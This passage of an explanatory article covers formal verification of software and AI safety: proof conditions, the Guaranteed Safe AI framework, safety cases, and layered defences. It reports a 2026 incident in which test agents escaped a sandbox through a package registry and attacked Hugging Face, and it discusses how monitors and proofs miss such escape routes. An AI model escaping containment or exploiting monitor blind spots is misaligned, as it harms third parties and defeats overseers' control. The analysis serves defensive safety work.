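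The proofs also exposed bugs. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

A proof of this kind about lean-zip's archive reader would have covered both of Gopinathan's bugs, because the runtime is part of the compiled program. But the guarantee has its own conditions:

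| Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The input is under 64 MB | Larger files |
| The program enters the library through one of the 239 tests | Applications that call the library in other ways |
| The program has a single thread | Errors that depend on the timing of several threads |
| It is a self-contained program for RISC-V processors | Versions for other processors, and libraries loaded while a program runs |
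| Linux and the processor behave as modelled, with a fixed amount of memory | Mistakes in the models, faulty hardware, and machines with less memory |

The processor matters because most computers and phones use x86 or Arm chips, not RISC-V. The C language leaves the effects of some mistakes undefined, so the same source code can compile into a safe program for one processor and an unsafe one for another. A user with an x86 laptop can take the RISC-V proof as strong evidence about the source code, but the theorem doesn't cover the program that runs on the laptop. Users also need the corrected version of any library that Claude had to patch.

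Other groups are working on more widely used processors. In October 2026 the security firms Zellic and V12 published a proof about a Linux program running on a 64-bit x86 processor. They believe it is the first proof to cover such a program from start to finish. Leip (2026) says in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. Chaudhuri and colleagues used a model of 64-bit Arm for their proofs about Signal.

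The no-crash property is also weak. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. A weak property is fine as long as people describe it accurately. Nagashima notes that Anthropic's report lists the adequacy of its specifications and machine models as limitations. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the verified properties instead of saying that software is "formally verified". When verification took years, readers could assume that researchers had proved something worthwhile, because their reputations depended on it. Readers can no longer assume this, because proofs now take much less work.

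Keles also points out that proofs about compiled programs still depend on models of the processor and of Linux, and those models need testing. Some projects publish a list of everything they trust. The Ethereum Foundation did this for SP1, a system that lets people confirm that a program ran correctly without rerunning it. The list includes the official RISC-V model, the tools that translate that model and SP1's code into Lean, and the theorem statements themselves. The announcement also makes clear that the proofs cover only some of SP1's rules.

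In Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. The proof would be valid even if the description were wrong, so the researchers tested the description by running more than 1.7 million random programs in both this interpreter and CPython, the standard one. According to OpenNET, the results agreed 99.95% of the time. They differed on about 850 programs, all of them known edge cases.

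### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want to extend this approach from libraries to AI systems that act in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others proposed a framework with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification says which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm.

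Suppose an AI controls the inlet of a water tank that holds 100 units. The world model says that an open inlet adds at most 2 units a minute and a closed one adds nothing. The specification says that the tank must never overflow. A small program reads the level once a minute and closes the inlet until the next reading if the level is above 98, whatever the AI wants. The proof has two cases:

- If the level is at most 98, it is at most 98 + 2 = 100 a minute later.
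- If the level is above 98, the inlet is closed and the level can't rise.

A tank that starts with no more than 100 units therefore never overflows. The AI doesn't appear in the proof and could be a neural network that nobody understands.

The example also shows the two main objections. An AI that keeps the tank empty satisfies the specification but leaves the town without water. Somebody can add a minimum water level to the specification, but nobody knows how to write down every harm that an AI could cause by giving advice, writing software or running a company. Keles makes a similar point about ordinary software. Engineers can define what a correct database does, but there is no formula for a good user interface.

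The other objection is that nobody can confirm the world model is right. If a storm raises the flow to 3 units a minute, the level can go from 98 to 101, and the tank overflows despite a valid proof. Engineers can measure the flow into a tank for years, but a model of how people, markets or living cells respond to an AI's actions is far harder to test, especially if the AI does things nobody has tried before. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach for this reason. The framework allows for some uncertainty, because a model can give ranges or probabilities instead of exact predictions, but those can be wrong too.

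Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the idea through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan for a separate organisation to do the machine-learning work and concentrated on tools for writing and checking models and specifications. The large proofs of 2026 supply much of what the framework needs from a verifier, but not its world model, because they model nothing beyond the processor and the operating system.

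### Proving something smaller

Most people who reply to these objections give up on defining harm in general and look for narrower properties that are still worth proving. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, thinks a specification of human values would have gaps that a powerful AI could exploit. Dougherty has also largely given up on proofs about neural networks themselves. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues produced such proofs in 2024 for tiny networks on a toy problem, but the work required grows so steeply with network size that Dougherty considers this close to a negative result. Gross and Agrawal have since co-written Anthropic's report on ordinary software.

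Dougherty would use proofs on the software around the AI. An AI that tries to escape or attack other systems will have a harder time if remote-login software and power-grid controls have no exploitable bugs. People could also allow an AI to act only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a specification they have fixed. Dougherty doesn't expect this to contain any AI forever, since an attacker may find a physical side channel, such as timing or power use, that the proof's model of the system leaves out. Dougherty therefore sees proof as one of several layers of defence, each with different weaknesses.

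Protocols suit this approach because their designers have already written down what the protocols should achieve. The Signal proofs cover forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after a theft. Neither property protects a user whose unlocked phone is in someone else's hands. Chaudhuri and colleagues say the Signal proofs are the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

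An incident in July 2026 suggests that sandboxes are less suited to proof than they look, because "the program never gets out" is not easy to define. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment. The only internet access was a limited connection through a package registry, which supplied software to the agents. The agents escaped through the registry, and about 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

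Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, ask whether a proof would have helped. They define a program as safe if

for every input x and every number of steps s, running the program on x for s steps causes no violation.

Passing tests cannot establish that a system is secure, because a single exploit the tests missed would prove otherwise. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined vulnerabilities that no test had covered. Kang and Kim conclude that tests give no assurance about the next input. This seems too strong when the next input resembles those already tested, because past results are then good statistical evidence, but it is about right when an attacker chooses the input.

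A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs by using an invariant, a property that is true at the start, that no step can destroy, and that rules out a violation. For a simplified version of the sandbox, the invariant could be "every open connection leads to the package registry":

- At the start there are no connections, so it is true.
- The only instruction that opens a connection checks the address first, so no step makes it false.
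- While it is true, no agent is connected to anything else.

This proof is valid, but the agents would still have escaped without ever violating the invariant. According to Kang and Kim, people had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but agents could also make it send requests to other servers.

A better model would have included those requests, and the proof would have failed and exposed the problem, but somebody has to think of including them. Nagashima gives another example of how much a sandbox depends on its surroundings. In 2026, researchers reported breaking out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used to isolate untrusted code, through a flaw in the networking software of its Linux host.

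### The assumption of consistency

Kang and Kim write that a safety proof depends on a sound verifier, adequate definitions, a model that fits the deployed system and a consistent underlying mathematical theory, none of which the proof can establish. As with Lean, people can prove the theory consistent only in a stronger theory, whose own consistency they then have to assume.

A consistent theory can prove some false statements, but Kang and Kim show that when it proves a safety claim of their kind, the claim is true within the model. Suppose a theory proves that an unsafe program is safe. Then some input x₀ causes a violation after some number of steps s₀. The theory can also prove that this violation happens, because running the program on x₀ for s₀ steps is a finite calculation. The theory would then prove both that the program is safe and that it isn't, so it would be inconsistent.

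Proofs do rely on the assumption that their theory is consistent, but this is not very worrying because all proofs in the same theory share that assumption. Without a proof, people have to take the safety of each new program on trust. Kang and Kim think the July failure was a mismatch between the model and the deployed system, and people have to check for such mismatches again in every system.

### What a safety case can infer

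A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants, and some AI developers now write them for their models. A proof can support a claim of this form in such a case:

This version of the program, in this configuration, never does X, unless one of the listed assumptions is false.

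The case then needs separate evidence for each assumption and a separate argument that avoiding X is enough for safety.

A simple bound shows which evidence matters most. If the proof is valid whenever its assumptions hold, an unsafe event requires at least one broken link, so its probability is at most the sum of the probabilities that each link is broken. Here are some invented figures for a sandbox:

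| Possible failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| The specification doesn't capture what "escape" means | 3% |
| The model doesn't match the deployed sandbox | 5% |
| The theorem contains an unnoticed assumption | 0.5% |
| The checker accepted a false proof | 0.01% |
| The compiler, the runtime or the hardware misbehaves | 0.5% |
| Upper limit on the probability of an escape | 9.01% |

A checker ten times as reliable would lower the limit only from 9.01% to 9.001%, while halving the risk that the model is wrong would lower it to 6.51%. The true probability of an escape may be well below the limit, since a flaw does no harm until something exploits it. But if a capable AI is searching for a way out, it would be unwise to assume that the probability is much lower.

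Other layers of defence can reduce the risk further. If a monitor stops 90% of the escapes that get past the proven sandbox, the limit falls to about 0.9%. But the monitor must not share the proof's weaknesses. A monitor that ignores traffic to the registry because everyone believes the registry only supplies packages would have missed the July escape for the same reason the proof did.

People can also use the proof to decide where to test. Running millions more tests of a proved property does little except check the model. Testers can make better use of their time by attacking the deployed system at the boundaries of the proof, where most of the bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study were. If the developers change the program, the configuration or the hardware, they have to reconsider the proof and the evidence for its assumptions.

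In a safety case, a proof about the sandbox can't establish that the AI inside it is harmless. Even if every assumption in the proof is true, the AI can still give users bad advice or a program with a backdoor, because the sandbox is supposed to let the AI's answers out.
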